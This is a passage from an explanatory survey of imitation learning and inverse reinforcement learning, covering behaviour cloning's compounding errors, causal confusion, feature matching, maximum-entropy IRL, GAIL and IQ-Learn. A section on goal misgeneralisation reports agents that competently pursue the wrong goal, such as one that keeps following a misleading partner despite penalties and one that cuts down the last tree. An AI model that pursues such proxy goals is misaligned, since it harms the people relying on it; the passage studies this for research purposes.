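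Continuous actions cause the most trouble. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task even when the system is stable (disturbances die away on their own). This can happen because the learner does not know the dynamics. Two different systems can produce recordings too similar to tell apart, and a policy that imitates the demonstrator well enough on both will destabilise one of them. In a test system built to be hard, random control signals eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settled down when no policy was steering it.

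The proof covers any method that learns only from the recordings and outputs a smooth, simple policy. That includes IRL if the learner has no further contact with the environment. Inferring a reward therefore does not prevent compounding error unless the learner also has a model of the dynamics or can practise.

Some forms of cloning can get around this result. Simchowitz and colleagues found that diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, performed better than an ordinary network. Action chunking, which means committing to a short sequence of actions at a time, helped further. Demonstrations that spread widely enough over the state space also avoid the problem, provided the demonstrator keeps the system stable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both action chunking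 and the use of wider demonstrations. Rounding continuous actions to a list of discrete ones is less reliable. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), the rounding itself makes the clone deviate from the demonstrator, and these deviations can build up without limit in a system that isn't stable enough.

### When the recorded action is no longer right

All of these results concern drift, where the clone ends up in states that the demonstrator rarely visited but in which the demonstrator's way of acting would still be right. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) defines *covariate shift* as a change in how often states occur, while the expert's action in each state stays the same.

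A changed context can make the recorded action itself wrong, as in the shop whose customers stop coming. Methods that keep a clone close to its demonstrations can't help there, because an empty shelf is a state the demonstrations already cover well.

DAgger would help only partly. If the shopkeeper reviewed the clone's orders after customers had stopped coming, the new answer for an empty shelf would be to order nothing. The table would then contain two answers for the same state, and a clone trained with log loss would learn a mixture of them. To use the new answers properly, the clone needs the level of demand as an input, or the engineer has to discard the old rows. Both options require information that the original recordings do not contain. It could come from demonstrations in the new context, or from a reward together with a model of the new dynamics.

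Some recent work treats drift and changed environments as separate problems. In simulations of a drone, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, use a different method for each. To limit drift, they train the clone to match both the expert's action and how that action changes with the state. To handle a changed environment, they add a controller that estimates the disturbance in flight and counteracts it, so that the drone behaves much as it did in training. This works well for wind, which the controller can largely cancel, but it would not help the shop's clone, because nothing the clone orders will bring the customers back.

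Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, address only covariate shift. They add easily collected recordings from novices and half-trained agents to the expert's, and weight each one by how expert-like it appears. When the robot later detects unfamiliar conditions, it trains on its own experience in the same way. They report better results than earlier methods in simulated environments with added noise. But the weights measure resemblance to the original expert, so they would not show that the expert's action had become unsuitable.

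### Stopping instead of guessing

A clone that can't determine the right action could at least stop. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives a method for this, with guarantees, for a learner that moves to an environment with different dynamics. The learner has recordings of both states and actions from the old environment, but its recordings of the expert in the new one show only states, as dashcam footage does.

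The method starts with every candidate policy that agrees with all the recorded actions, and picks one of them to act. It then uses footage from the new environment to pick a small set of the others as validators, choosing ones that are likely to disagree with the acting policy before it departs from the expert. The learner stops as soon as any validator would take a different action.

In the corridor, "always step right" and "take the shorter way round" both fit recordings made without a bench. They disagree when a bench appears on the right, so a learner that uses one as its policy and the other as a validator would stop there. Stopping is better than a ten-step detour if someone is available to take over, but the learner still hasn't learned to go left.

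Goel and colleagues prove that the learner will rarely stop in the old environment and will do nearly as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. Both guarantees improve with the square root of the number of recordings, but the constants are large. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, keeping both the stopping rate and the shortfall from the expert to 10% takes about two million recordings of each kind, compared with the 1,400 that cloning needs when the environment stays the same. These are worst-case figures, so fewer recordings may be enough in practice.

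The guarantee has two other limits. It covers the learner's performance in the new environment only until the learner stops, so a learner that stopped immediately would meet the guarantee and do nothing useful. The basic result also assumes that the expert follows the same policy in both environments, with the new dynamics only leading to different states. The shop example breaks that assumption. Every policy that fits the old recordings orders a unit for the empty shelf, so no validator would flag the order. An extension of the theory covers experts who change their policy, but its guarantee weakens as the change grows.

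### Cues that accompany the action

A clone can also fail in a familiar context by relying on the wrong part of its input. De Haan and colleagues describe two clones that learn to drive from the same recordings, but only the first has the dashboard in view as well as the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first clone learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions very well, but when it drives, it doesn't brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until somebody brakes.

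A clone can mistake an effect of the demonstrator's action for its cause. Researchers mostly call this causal confusion, though some call it *causal misidentification*. The action and its effect always occur together in the recordings because the demonstrator is driving, but this correlation breaks down when the clone takes over. Validation on held-out recordings can't reveal the error because they contain the same correlation. In one driving simulation, a clone that also received the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other clone.

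As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then finding out which subset gives the right behaviour. The learner can ask the expert about the states where the choice of subset changes the action most, which takes far fewer questions than DAgger. Or it can try different subsets in the environment and compare their total rewards. The second option uses a reward, but only to choose among cloned policies.

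*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that those experiments used simplified environments where the researchers had added the misleading cue themselves. Its own method needs only recordings and addresses one common case, in which a clone that sees its recent history learns to repeat its last action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the broader problem of misleading cues "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and lists driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped. It finds that each case has needed either its own fix or expensive queries to the expert, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

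Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, offer a more general method, InneR, that needs no extra data. Suppose a robot arm is stacking blocks and a banana lies on the table. If moving the banana slightly doesn't change the right action at one moment, it probably doesn't at similar moments. InneR measures how the policy's output responds to small changes in each input, groups states with similar patterns of response, and penalises the policy's responses to the changes that matter least in each group. Older methods reduce the policy's response to everything, including the block it is supposed to pick up, and in most of these tests they did worse than plain cloning.

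The researchers tested it on a simulated drone that had to land on a target. A decoy position in the input was strongly correlated with the true target (0.9) during training but uncorrelated with it in the test. They also tested a real robot arm on three tasks, with and without an apple, an orange and a banana in view.

| Success rate | Plain cloning | With InneR |
|---|---|---|
| Drone, decoy no longer informative, standard network | 77.0% | 88.4% |
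| Drone, decoy no longer informative, diffusion policy | 59.4% | 76.6% |
| Robot arm, no distractors | 73% | 75% |
| Robot arm, three distractors | 18% | 57% |

The gain on the arm is large, and the near-tie without distractors suggests that it comes from ignoring irrelevant objects. But each figure for the arm comes from 20 trials per task, and in simulation, training took 5 times as long for a diffusion policy and 6.5 times as long for a standard network. The policies also received a list of object positions rather than camera images, and Christie and colleagues have not yet tried the method on images. The improvement is in robustness to false cues, since the true target was always in the drone's input and the right way to land on it never changed.

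### Goals and varied recordings

A clone can handle many changes of context if it can observe them and its training data includes examples of them. The engineer adds the goal or the context $c$ to the input and trains a policy $\pi(a \mid s, c)$ with the same loss as before. A drone clone that receives its destination as input and trains on flights to many destinations can learn to reduce the distance to whichever destination it is given. A shop clone that receives the recent level of demand and trains on recordings from busy and quiet months can learn to stop ordering when the customers leave.

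*Physical AI* distinguishes recordings that cover different environments and objects from repeated recordings under the same conditions, and the kart shows how little the second kind can add. The recordings also have to vary in the right respects, because recordings of a thousand different corridors don't show which way to go round a bench if none of the corridors has one.

A clone can ignore the goal even when the goal is part of its input. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* cites general-purpose robot policies that base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. This can happen when each viewpoint in the recordings appears with only one task, because the policy can then predict the action from the picture alone. Recording several tasks from each viewpoint removes this shortcut.

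Engineers can sometimes create the variety themselves. Christie and colleagues recorded only 25 to 50 demonstrations of each task for the robot arm, then added copies in which the arm and objects were rotated about the robot's base or mirrored, which gave them 100 to 300. This extends the clone to positions that nobody demonstrated, but the engineer must know that the correct action rotates or mirrors with the scene. That is a safe assumption for pushing a pot, but not for moving through a corridor where people keep to the right, because a robot trained on mirrored recordings would learn to pass on the left.

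## How a reward is inferred and turned back into behaviour

A learner that infers a reward has to guess one and test it against the recordings, and the only way to test a guess is to work out what behaviour it would produce. Arora and Doshi describe a loop that many IRL methods follow:

1. Guess a reward, usually by choosing starting values for the feature weights.
2. Find the behaviour that this reward favours, by planning or reinforcement learning.
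3. Compare that behaviour with the demonstrations.
4. Adjust the reward to shrink the difference, and return to step 2.

At the bench, for example, a learner that sets $w$ too high plans the long detour to the right. The demonstrator went left, so the learner lowers $w$ and replans until its path also goes left. IRL methods vary mainly in how they measure the difference in step 3 and in which reward they pick when several reduce that difference to zero.

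### Which rewards fit a policy

Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with a learner that knows the demonstrator's whole policy as well as the dynamics. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. Let $P_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows the policy, and $P_a$ the table when it takes action $a$ in every state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$ and in every state,

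$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the long-run value of each state under the policy. The demonstrator's action must therefore lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives this from the formula for the best action. The agent collects the reward of its current state whichever action it takes, so that term cancels, leaving only the expected value of the next state to compare.

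For example, a demonstrator in a world with two rooms might walk from room A to room B and stay there. Room B is then worth $R_B/(1-\gamma)$ and room A is worth $R_A + \gamma R_B/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is $R_B - R_A$, so the demonstrated behaviour is optimal if $R_B \ge R_A$. Rewards of 1 for B and 0 for A satisfy this condition, and so do 100 and 99. Zero for both rooms also satisfies it, because every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero.

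To choose among these rewards, Ng and Russell looked for the one under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by the largest total margin, with a penalty for large rewards. *Lecture 23*, from the Indian Institute of Science, notes that other studies use different secondary objectives, depending on the application. Each of these rules gives the learner a definite answer, but the demonstrator's behaviour fits the rejected rewards equally well, so the answer may be wrong when the rooms change.

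### Matching features

A learner usually has some recordings and not the whole policy. For this case, Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a method that can succeed without the true reward. If the reward is $w \cdot \phi(s)$, a weighted sum of features, the expected return of a policy is

$$w \cdot \mu(\pi), \qquad \text{where } \mu(\pi) = E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

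The vector $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same return, whatever the weights. So a learner that matches the demonstrator's number of collisions and time in each lane does just as well, even if it has inferred the wrong weights.

The method keeps a list of policies, starting with an arbitrary one. In each round, the learner finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when this margin is no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. An engineer can then pick a policy from the list, or the learner can draw one at random at the start of each run, with odds that make the average features match the demonstrator's.

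The number of recordings that guarantees this result depends on the number of features $k$ and not on the number of states:

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

With 15 features, 95% confidence and a shortfall of at most a tenth of the largest possible return, this comes to about 19,000 recordings. Abbeel and Ng needed far less data. One of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learner learned every style. The "nice" driver avoided collisions and preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" one hit as many cars as possible. The learned weight on collisions was −0.08 for the nice style and +0.23 for the nasty one.

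The learner reproduced the driving more accurately than the preferences behind it. The nice driver was meant to prefer the middle lane to the left lane, but the learned weights for the two were almost identical (0.0078 and 0.0077). The learner still divided its time between the lanes much as the driver had. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers only how well the learner performs in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Matching the driver there is weak evidence that the same weights would work on a different road.

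They also compared their method with three simple ways of copying actions, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Their method needed far fewer recordings to approach the expert's performance. But the comparison heavily favoured it, because it was given the dynamics and its features were the 64 blocks of cells from which the researchers had built the true reward. One of the copying methods repeated the expert's action in cells the expert had visited and acted at random everywhere else. The other two used a single rule for each block, which was too coarse to match the expert with any amount of data.

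### Paths with probabilities

Real demonstrators are inconsistent, and many different mixtures of policies can then match their average features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this ambiguity by assigning a probability to every path:

$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ its total features and $\theta$ the reward weights, so $\theta^\top f_\zeta$ is the path's total reward. $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's average features, so it adds no preference beyond what those averages require. Kretzschmar and colleagues used the same form for pedestrians.

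The learner chooses the weights that make the recorded paths most likely. The gradient of the log-likelihood $L$ is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta \mid \theta)\, f_\zeta,$$

the demonstrators' average features $\tilde f$ minus the averages that the model predicts. If drivers pay fewer tolls than the model predicts, the learner makes tolls less attractive. Learning stops when the averages match. With deterministic dynamics the likelihood has no false peaks, so small steps uphill lead to the best fit.

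The sum runs over every possible path, and the number of paths grows exponentially with length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them all by making two passes over the map. For each road segment, a backward pass from the destination adds up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish the trip from there. The ratios between these sums give the probability of each turn. A forward pass from the starting point then uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each segment. Every gradient step requires both passes.

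### A choice between two routes

Suppose drivers can take route A, which lasts 10 minutes and has no toll, or route B, which lasts 7 minutes and has one. They choose A 75% of the time. Let $m$ be the penalty for a minute and $k$ the penalty for a toll. The rewards are $-10m$ for A and $-7m-k$ for B, so

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{k-3m} = \frac{0.75}{0.25} = 3, \qquad\text{and}\qquad k - 3m = \ln 3 \approx 1.10.$$

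This is one equation with two unknowns. On a new trip that takes 30 minutes without a toll or 15 minutes with one, the odds of a driver taking the free route are $e^{k-15m}$. These odds depend heavily on which solution the learner has picked.

| Minute penalty $m$ | Toll penalty $k$ | Minutes a driver would spend to avoid a toll | Free route, old trip | Free route, new trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
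| 0.2 | 1.70 | 8.5 | 75% | 21% |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 25 | 75% | 62% |
| 0 | 1.10 | No limit | 75% | 75% |
| −0.33 | 0.11 | No limit | 75% | 99% |

The last row looks absurd because it implies that drivers enjoy every extra minute in the car, but a learner that starts with both weights at zero and follows the gradient ends up there. With zero weights, the model splits the traffic evenly, which gives averages of 8.5 minutes and 0.5 tolls. The real averages are 9.25 minutes and 0.25 tolls, so the gradient makes tolls less attractive and minutes *more* attractive until the shares match. An engineer would normally forbid a negative penalty for time, in which case the same procedure stops at the third row. That row is better, but it still implies that drivers don't care how long the trip takes.

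The learner needs data from a trip on which paying the toll saves something other than three minutes. More data on the same trip can't help, and neither can data on a trip that takes 40 minutes without a toll or 37 with one, because the toll again saves three minutes. Suppose 52% of drivers take the free route on a trip that takes 20 minutes without a toll or 12 with one. Then $k - 8m \approx 0.08$, and subtracting this from the first equation gives $5m \approx 1.02$. So $m$ is about 0.20 and $k$ about 1.71, and the forecast for the new trip is 21%.

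In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove a general version of this for demonstrators who, like these drivers, choose with some randomness. Demonstrations in one environment are not enough to identify the reward, but it can be identified from demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount factors.

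The exponential formula can also mislead when the set of routes changes. If the city opens a second free road alongside A, also 10 minutes long, the model gives the three routes odds of 3 to 3 to 1. The free roads' combined share rises from 75% to 86%, although most drivers would probably treat them as one option. Some other IRL models apply the exponential to each turn rather than to the whole path. Ziebart and colleagues criticise these models with an example of three equally good paths, two of which begin with the same turn. The turn-by-turn model gives those two 25% each and the other 50%, while their own model gives each path a third. If the two paths that share a first turn are nearly the same, the turn-by-turn answer might be closer to how people choose.

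### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tried their model on over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the remaining 7,403.

| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% correct |
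|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, nothing learned | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum-margin IRL | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn-by-turn IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Whole-path IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The path model did best, but only slightly better than the turn-by-turn model. A planner that uses only travel times gets most of each route right, so the map and the planning account for much of the success.

Ziebart and colleagues treat each destination as a place where costs stop, so each trip is a slightly different MDP, but all the trips share one set of weights. This lets the learner plan to an address that no driver in the training data visited. They contrast this with an earlier model that learned turn probabilities directly from location data. Closing one road can change the best turn across the whole network, so the earlier model needs separate probabilities for every destination and every closure, and has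 very little data for each. A cloned policy that takes the destination and the closures as inputs could share what it learns between trips, but it would have to learn how distant closures affect the best turn, which a planner computes.

Ziebart and colleagues say that the model can generalise to road networks it has not encountered. They did not test this, because all the trips were in and around one city. Later systems applied IRL to route planning in Google Maps worldwide.

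The path formula works less well when the dynamics are random, because it can treat a lucky outcome as though the agent had chosen it. Maximum *causal* entropy IRL corrects this by basing each decision only on what the agent has seen so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time. The agent's choices now follow from a function $Q(s,a)$, the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

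$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, E[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}.$$

The agent takes better actions exponentially more often, and "better" includes the prospects after each possible outcome.

### GAIL: matching behaviour without a lasting reward

Step 2 of the loop is fast on a road map, but for a walking robot with unknown dynamics it can require a complete run of reinforcement learning for every guess at the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why a learner should do this if it only needs to imitate the expert. They proved that a learner that finds a reward by maximum causal entropy IRL, with no restriction on the reward, and then optimises it in the same environment will visit each state and take each action as often as the expert does. Their method, GAIL, aims to match these frequencies directly.

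GAIL trains a policy alongside a *discriminator*, a network that estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a given state and action came from the learner and not from the expert. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates these from the expert's.
3. Treat $\log D(s,a)$ as a cost, and change the policy slightly to reduce it.

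With $H(\pi)$ as a measure of the policy's randomness and $\lambda$ as its weight, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; E_\pi[\log D(s,a)] + E_{\text{expert}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

If the learner takes an action three times as often as the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.75 and the cost is −0.29. If the expert takes an action three times as often as the learner, the output is 0.25 and the cost is −1.39. The lower cost shifts the policy towards actions the expert takes more often.

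Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid walk, cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. Cloning did well on four other walking and running tasks once it had enough data, and on a reaching task it needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL's advantage comes from practice, because its policy reaches unfamiliar states during training and learns to return from them. It needed a lot of practice, about as much as the researchers had used to train the expert from the true reward.

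All these tests took place in the environment where the learner had trained, and GAIL is not designed to produce anything that could be optimised elsewhere. If training succeeds completely, the learner takes each action in each situation as often as the expert does. The best discriminator then outputs 0.5 everywhere, so the cost is the same for every action. An agent that optimised this cost in a new building would have no reason to prefer one corridor to another. A discriminator saved earlier in training is no safer to use, because it was trained to tell the expert from one half-trained policy. Osa and colleagues do not fully count GAIL as an IRL method, since it does not recover the reward. A later variant, AIRL, changes the discriminator so that it can yield a reusable reward.

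### IQ-Learn: one function for reward and policy

Training two networks against each other is often unstable. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid it by learning only the function $Q$. The policy follows from $Q$ by the formula for maximum causal entropy, and so does the reward, if one turns the first equation round:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, E[V(s')].$$

If $Q$ at a junction is 2 for going straight on and 1 for turning, the policy goes straight on 73% of the time, and $V$ is $\log(e^2 + e^1) \approx 2.31$. If an earlier action with a $Q$ of 1.5 always leads to this junction and $\gamma$ is 0.9, that action's reward is $1.5 - 0.9 \times 2.31 \approx -0.58$.

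Training adjusts $Q$ so that the expert's actions earn high rewards under this formula compared with those of the policy that $Q$ implies. Each $Q$ determines its own best policy, so training searches for a single function instead of optimising a reward and a policy against each other. When the actions form a short list, any local optimum of this search is also the best solution overall. Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn did 3 to 7 times better than earlier methods on a set of Atari games, with a third of the interaction with the environment, and that its rewards correlated strongly with the true ones.

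A learned $Q$ does not transfer directly, because its values include the dynamics under which the expert acted. In the shop, ordering a unit for the empty shelf has a high $Q$ because a customer will probably buy it. When the customers stop coming, a learner that follows the old $Q$ still places the order, just as a clone would. It first has to recover the reward by subtracting the value of next states in the *old* environment from $Q$, and then solve for a new $Q$ under the new demand. If it uses next states from the new environment in the subtraction, the recovered reward is wrong for both environments.

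A reward can be computed from $Q$ in one step, but computing $Q$ from a reward requires solving the whole decision problem. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this asymmetry to avoid repeated planning, which they call "a notorious obstacle in IRL". Their learner estimates a probability distribution over $Q$-functions, which implies a distribution over rewards. For the two routes, such a learner could keep both $m = 0.2$ and $m = 0.05$ as possibilities, so its forecast for the new trip would range from 21% to 62%. That is less satisfying than one number, but an engineer could see from the range that they should collect a second kind of trip. The method also works from raw images, which no earlier Bayesian IRL method had done.

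### Planning again or reusing the policy

A learned reward generalises further than a copied policy only when someone reruns step 2 in the new context. The policy that fits the first trip is "take the free route 75% of the time". If it is applied unchanged to the new trip, it still puts 75% of drivers on the free route. The forecast falls to 21% only when someone enters the new travel times and recomputes the odds. Until then, a learner with the correct weights behaves the same as a learner with a copied policy.

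Some robots recompute their plans continually, as the doorway robot from Kathuria and colleagues did. Where planning is too slow, an engineer can train a policy on the reward in advance, across many contexts, and deploy it without further training. Wang and colleagues did this using their simulator made from walking videos. But once trained, such a policy no longer uses the reward. Like a cloned policy, it is a network that maps situations to actions, and it can pick up the same kinds of false cue.

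*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, drawn at random for each episode. It earned a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order after the partner left. The researchers then paired the agent with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and collecting penalties, even though its input included its recent rewards and penalties. It did far worse than a policy that moved at random.

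Nothing was wrong with the reward. Engineers had written it by hand, and it penalised exactly the right things, so the failure can't be due to poor inference. In training, "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" had led to the same actions, much as the dashboard light and the driver's braking had coincided for the clone. An agent that planned afresh from the reward would have had a reason to abandon the partner after the first penalty. (The training also included a side task of predicting where the partner was, which may have strengthened the habit.)

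Shah and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases like this, in which a system remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They distinguish it from a loss of competence. For example, when they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which did much less harm than following the wrong partner.

More varied training can fix the problem. In a second experiment, an agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Monsters were nearly always around in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on 25-step episodes learned to seek shields. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed instead of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen what happens after the monsters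 are gone, and it behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

An agent can reuse a policy safely if its training covered the differences that matter, but someone has to anticipate those differences. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples don't indicate how common it is. The agent with the partner is stronger evidence on this point because it came from another team's project and wasn't built to fail.

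### What the second optimisation costs

To turn a reward into behaviour in a new context, the learner needs a model of that context or practice in it, which can be easy or impossible to get. In route planning, a map and current travel times are nearly enough. In the shop, the learner needs a forecast of demand, but nobody might have one after the customers disappear.

An agent that learns by practising in the real environment can do lasting damage before it learns to avoid it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learned continuously and always received the correct reward. As it got better at chopping, it cleared nearly all the trees, then went a long time with almost no reward before it learned to leave some standing. In versions where a cleared forest could not regrow, it still cut down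 the last tree.

IRL also takes a lot of computing time. According to Arora and Doshi, solving the decision problem takes up most of each pass through the IRL loop, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them. A robot arm with six joints has a million states if each joint can take ten positions, and a trillion if each joint can also move at ten speeds. GAIL and IQ-Learn avoid solving the full problem for every guess at the reward, but turning a reward into behaviour still requires at least one more optimisation in each new environment, unless a policy trained in advance already covers that environment.

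The dynamics also matter while the learner is inferring the reward. Arora and Doshi point out that IRL's accuracy depends on how well the learner models the demonstrator's situation, including any noise in the demonstrator's movements. If a demonstrating robot's wheels pull slightly to the left and the learner's model omits this, the learner may conclude that being on the left is rewarded. It would then apply that mistaken reward in every new building, even on robots whose wheels run straight.

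## When a reward is simpler to learn than a policy

Inferring a reward and optimising it takes more computation than copying actions. The usual argument for doing it anyway is that a reward is simpler than a policy and so takes less data to learn. A simple counting example shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose a robot moves on a grid of 100 cells, each covered in paving, grass or mud, and any cell can be its goal. A policy stored as a table of the right move for every cell and goal has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. A reward needs three weights, one for each type of ground, plus the location of the current goal. If some of the paving becomes grass, thousands of table entries may have to change, but the three weights stay the same.

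A learner needs more data to choose among more candidates. A policy table with 10,000 entries and four possible moves per entry can be filled in $4^{10{,}000}$ ways. A reward with three weights, each taking one of 100 values, has a million possible versions and, ignoring ties, at most a million policies are optimal for one of them. Under Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning, a learner needs about 1,400 demonstrations to choose among a million policies, and about 1.1 million to get the same guarantee for the full set of tables.

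Much of the complexity has moved into the other things the robot needs to choose a move: a map of the ground with 100 labels, a rule for what each move does, and a planner. The planner has to evaluate four moves in each of 100 cells, and repeat this 18 times before a goal in one corner affects the opposite corner. This takes about 7,200 small calculations, whereas the table needs one lookup per step. If the robot has only one goal on one map, the table needs just 100 entries, the same number as the map. The advantage of learning the reward grows with the number of goals and maps, provided that someone supplies the maps.

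The count also overstates how complex a policy is, because engineers rarely store a policy as a table. On open ground, the rule "move towards the goal" replaces most of the 10,000 entries, and a neural network can learn such regularities. A fairer comparison would measure how compactly the same type of network can express the reward and the policy.

### How large the gap can get

In *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) constructed a task in which even a neural network can't represent the policy compactly. The state is a number between 0 and 1, written in binary. At each step the digits shift one place to the left and the first digit drops off. The agent earns a point whenever the first digit is 1. It can also take a small penalty to flip the digit that will reach the front about $H$ steps later, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly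 the number of steps that matter under discounting. The best policy is to flip that digit whenever it is 0.

The dynamics for each action are piecewise linear in the state, with at most three pieces, but the optimal policy has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, which is over two million when $\gamma = 0.95$. Dong and colleagues proved that any piecewise linear policy needs exponentially many pieces to achieve even 92% of the best possible return, so a network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide. A planner avoids this problem because it only has to represent the reward and the dynamics.

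But the sentence "if the digit is 0, flip it" fully describes this policy. The policy is complex only for a learner that has to build it from straight pieces. Whether a reward is simpler than a policy depends on the type of learner, so counting table entries or network pieces can't show which is simpler for every learner.

Optimal behaviour can also be hard to compute even when the reward is simple. Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, constructed tasks in which a very shallow circuit can compute the reward and the dynamics, but finding the optimal action is NP-complete. No known algorithm, whether a planner or a policy, solves such problems efficiently in every case. A learner with exactly the right reward and a perfect model could therefore still fail to find the optimal action.

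### Forward progress over rough ground

Those tasks were built to make a mathematical point. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, looked at how much behaviour a short reward can produce in a more natural setting. They trained three simulated bodies: a two-legged walker that could move only in a vertical plane, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The four-legged robot's reward was

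$$r = v_x + 0.05\,n_z - 0.01\,\lVert u \rVert^2,$$

where $v_x$ is its forward speed, $n_z$ measures how upright it is and $\lVert u \rVert^2$ measures the effort in its joints. The other two rewards had a few more terms, such as a penalty when the humanoid strayed from the middle of the track. None of them mentioned obstacles.

Each episode took place on a new course with a mix of hurdles, gaps, ramps, walls and raised platforms. The agents learned to run, jump over hurdles and gaps, and crouch under platforms. The two-legged walker cleared hurdles nearly as tall as itself. The four-legged robot learned which obstacles to climb and which to walk round, and it turned left or right as the walls required. This resembles the walker at the bench, who also changes sides while wanting the same thing.

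The variety came from the terrain, since on flat ground the same reward gives the agents no reason to jump. A walker trained on courses where the hurdles gradually got taller improved faster than one trained on high and low hurdles at random. Training on hurdles also tended to make the agents more robust to changes they could not sense, such as slippery ground or weaker joints, although the advantage was clear only in some tests.

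The humanoid's results were less reliable, which shows that a short reward can still be hard to get right. They varied widely between training runs and depended on details of the reward and on the rule for ending an episode, and some of the gaits looked odd.

As in Chen and colleagues' study, the researchers wrote the rewards by hand rather than inferring them from recordings. A cloned policy that also received the shape of the ground ahead might have learned the same skills from recordings on enough different courses. Testing whether the reward is easier to learn than the policy requires learning both from the same data.

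### Two routes to the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, made this comparison using language models. A language model is a policy whose state is the prompt and the text so far, and whose action is the next token (a word or part of one). The dynamics add that token to the text. The data were pairs of summaries of forum posts, with a record of which summary a person preferred. These are comparisons, not demonstrations, but Swamy and colleagues argue that their analysis also applies to imitating demonstrated text.

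Engineers can train the policy directly on such data to make the preferred summaries more likely than the rejected ones, as in the widely used method of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Or they can first fit a *reward model*, a network that scores finished summaries, and then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to write summaries that score highly.

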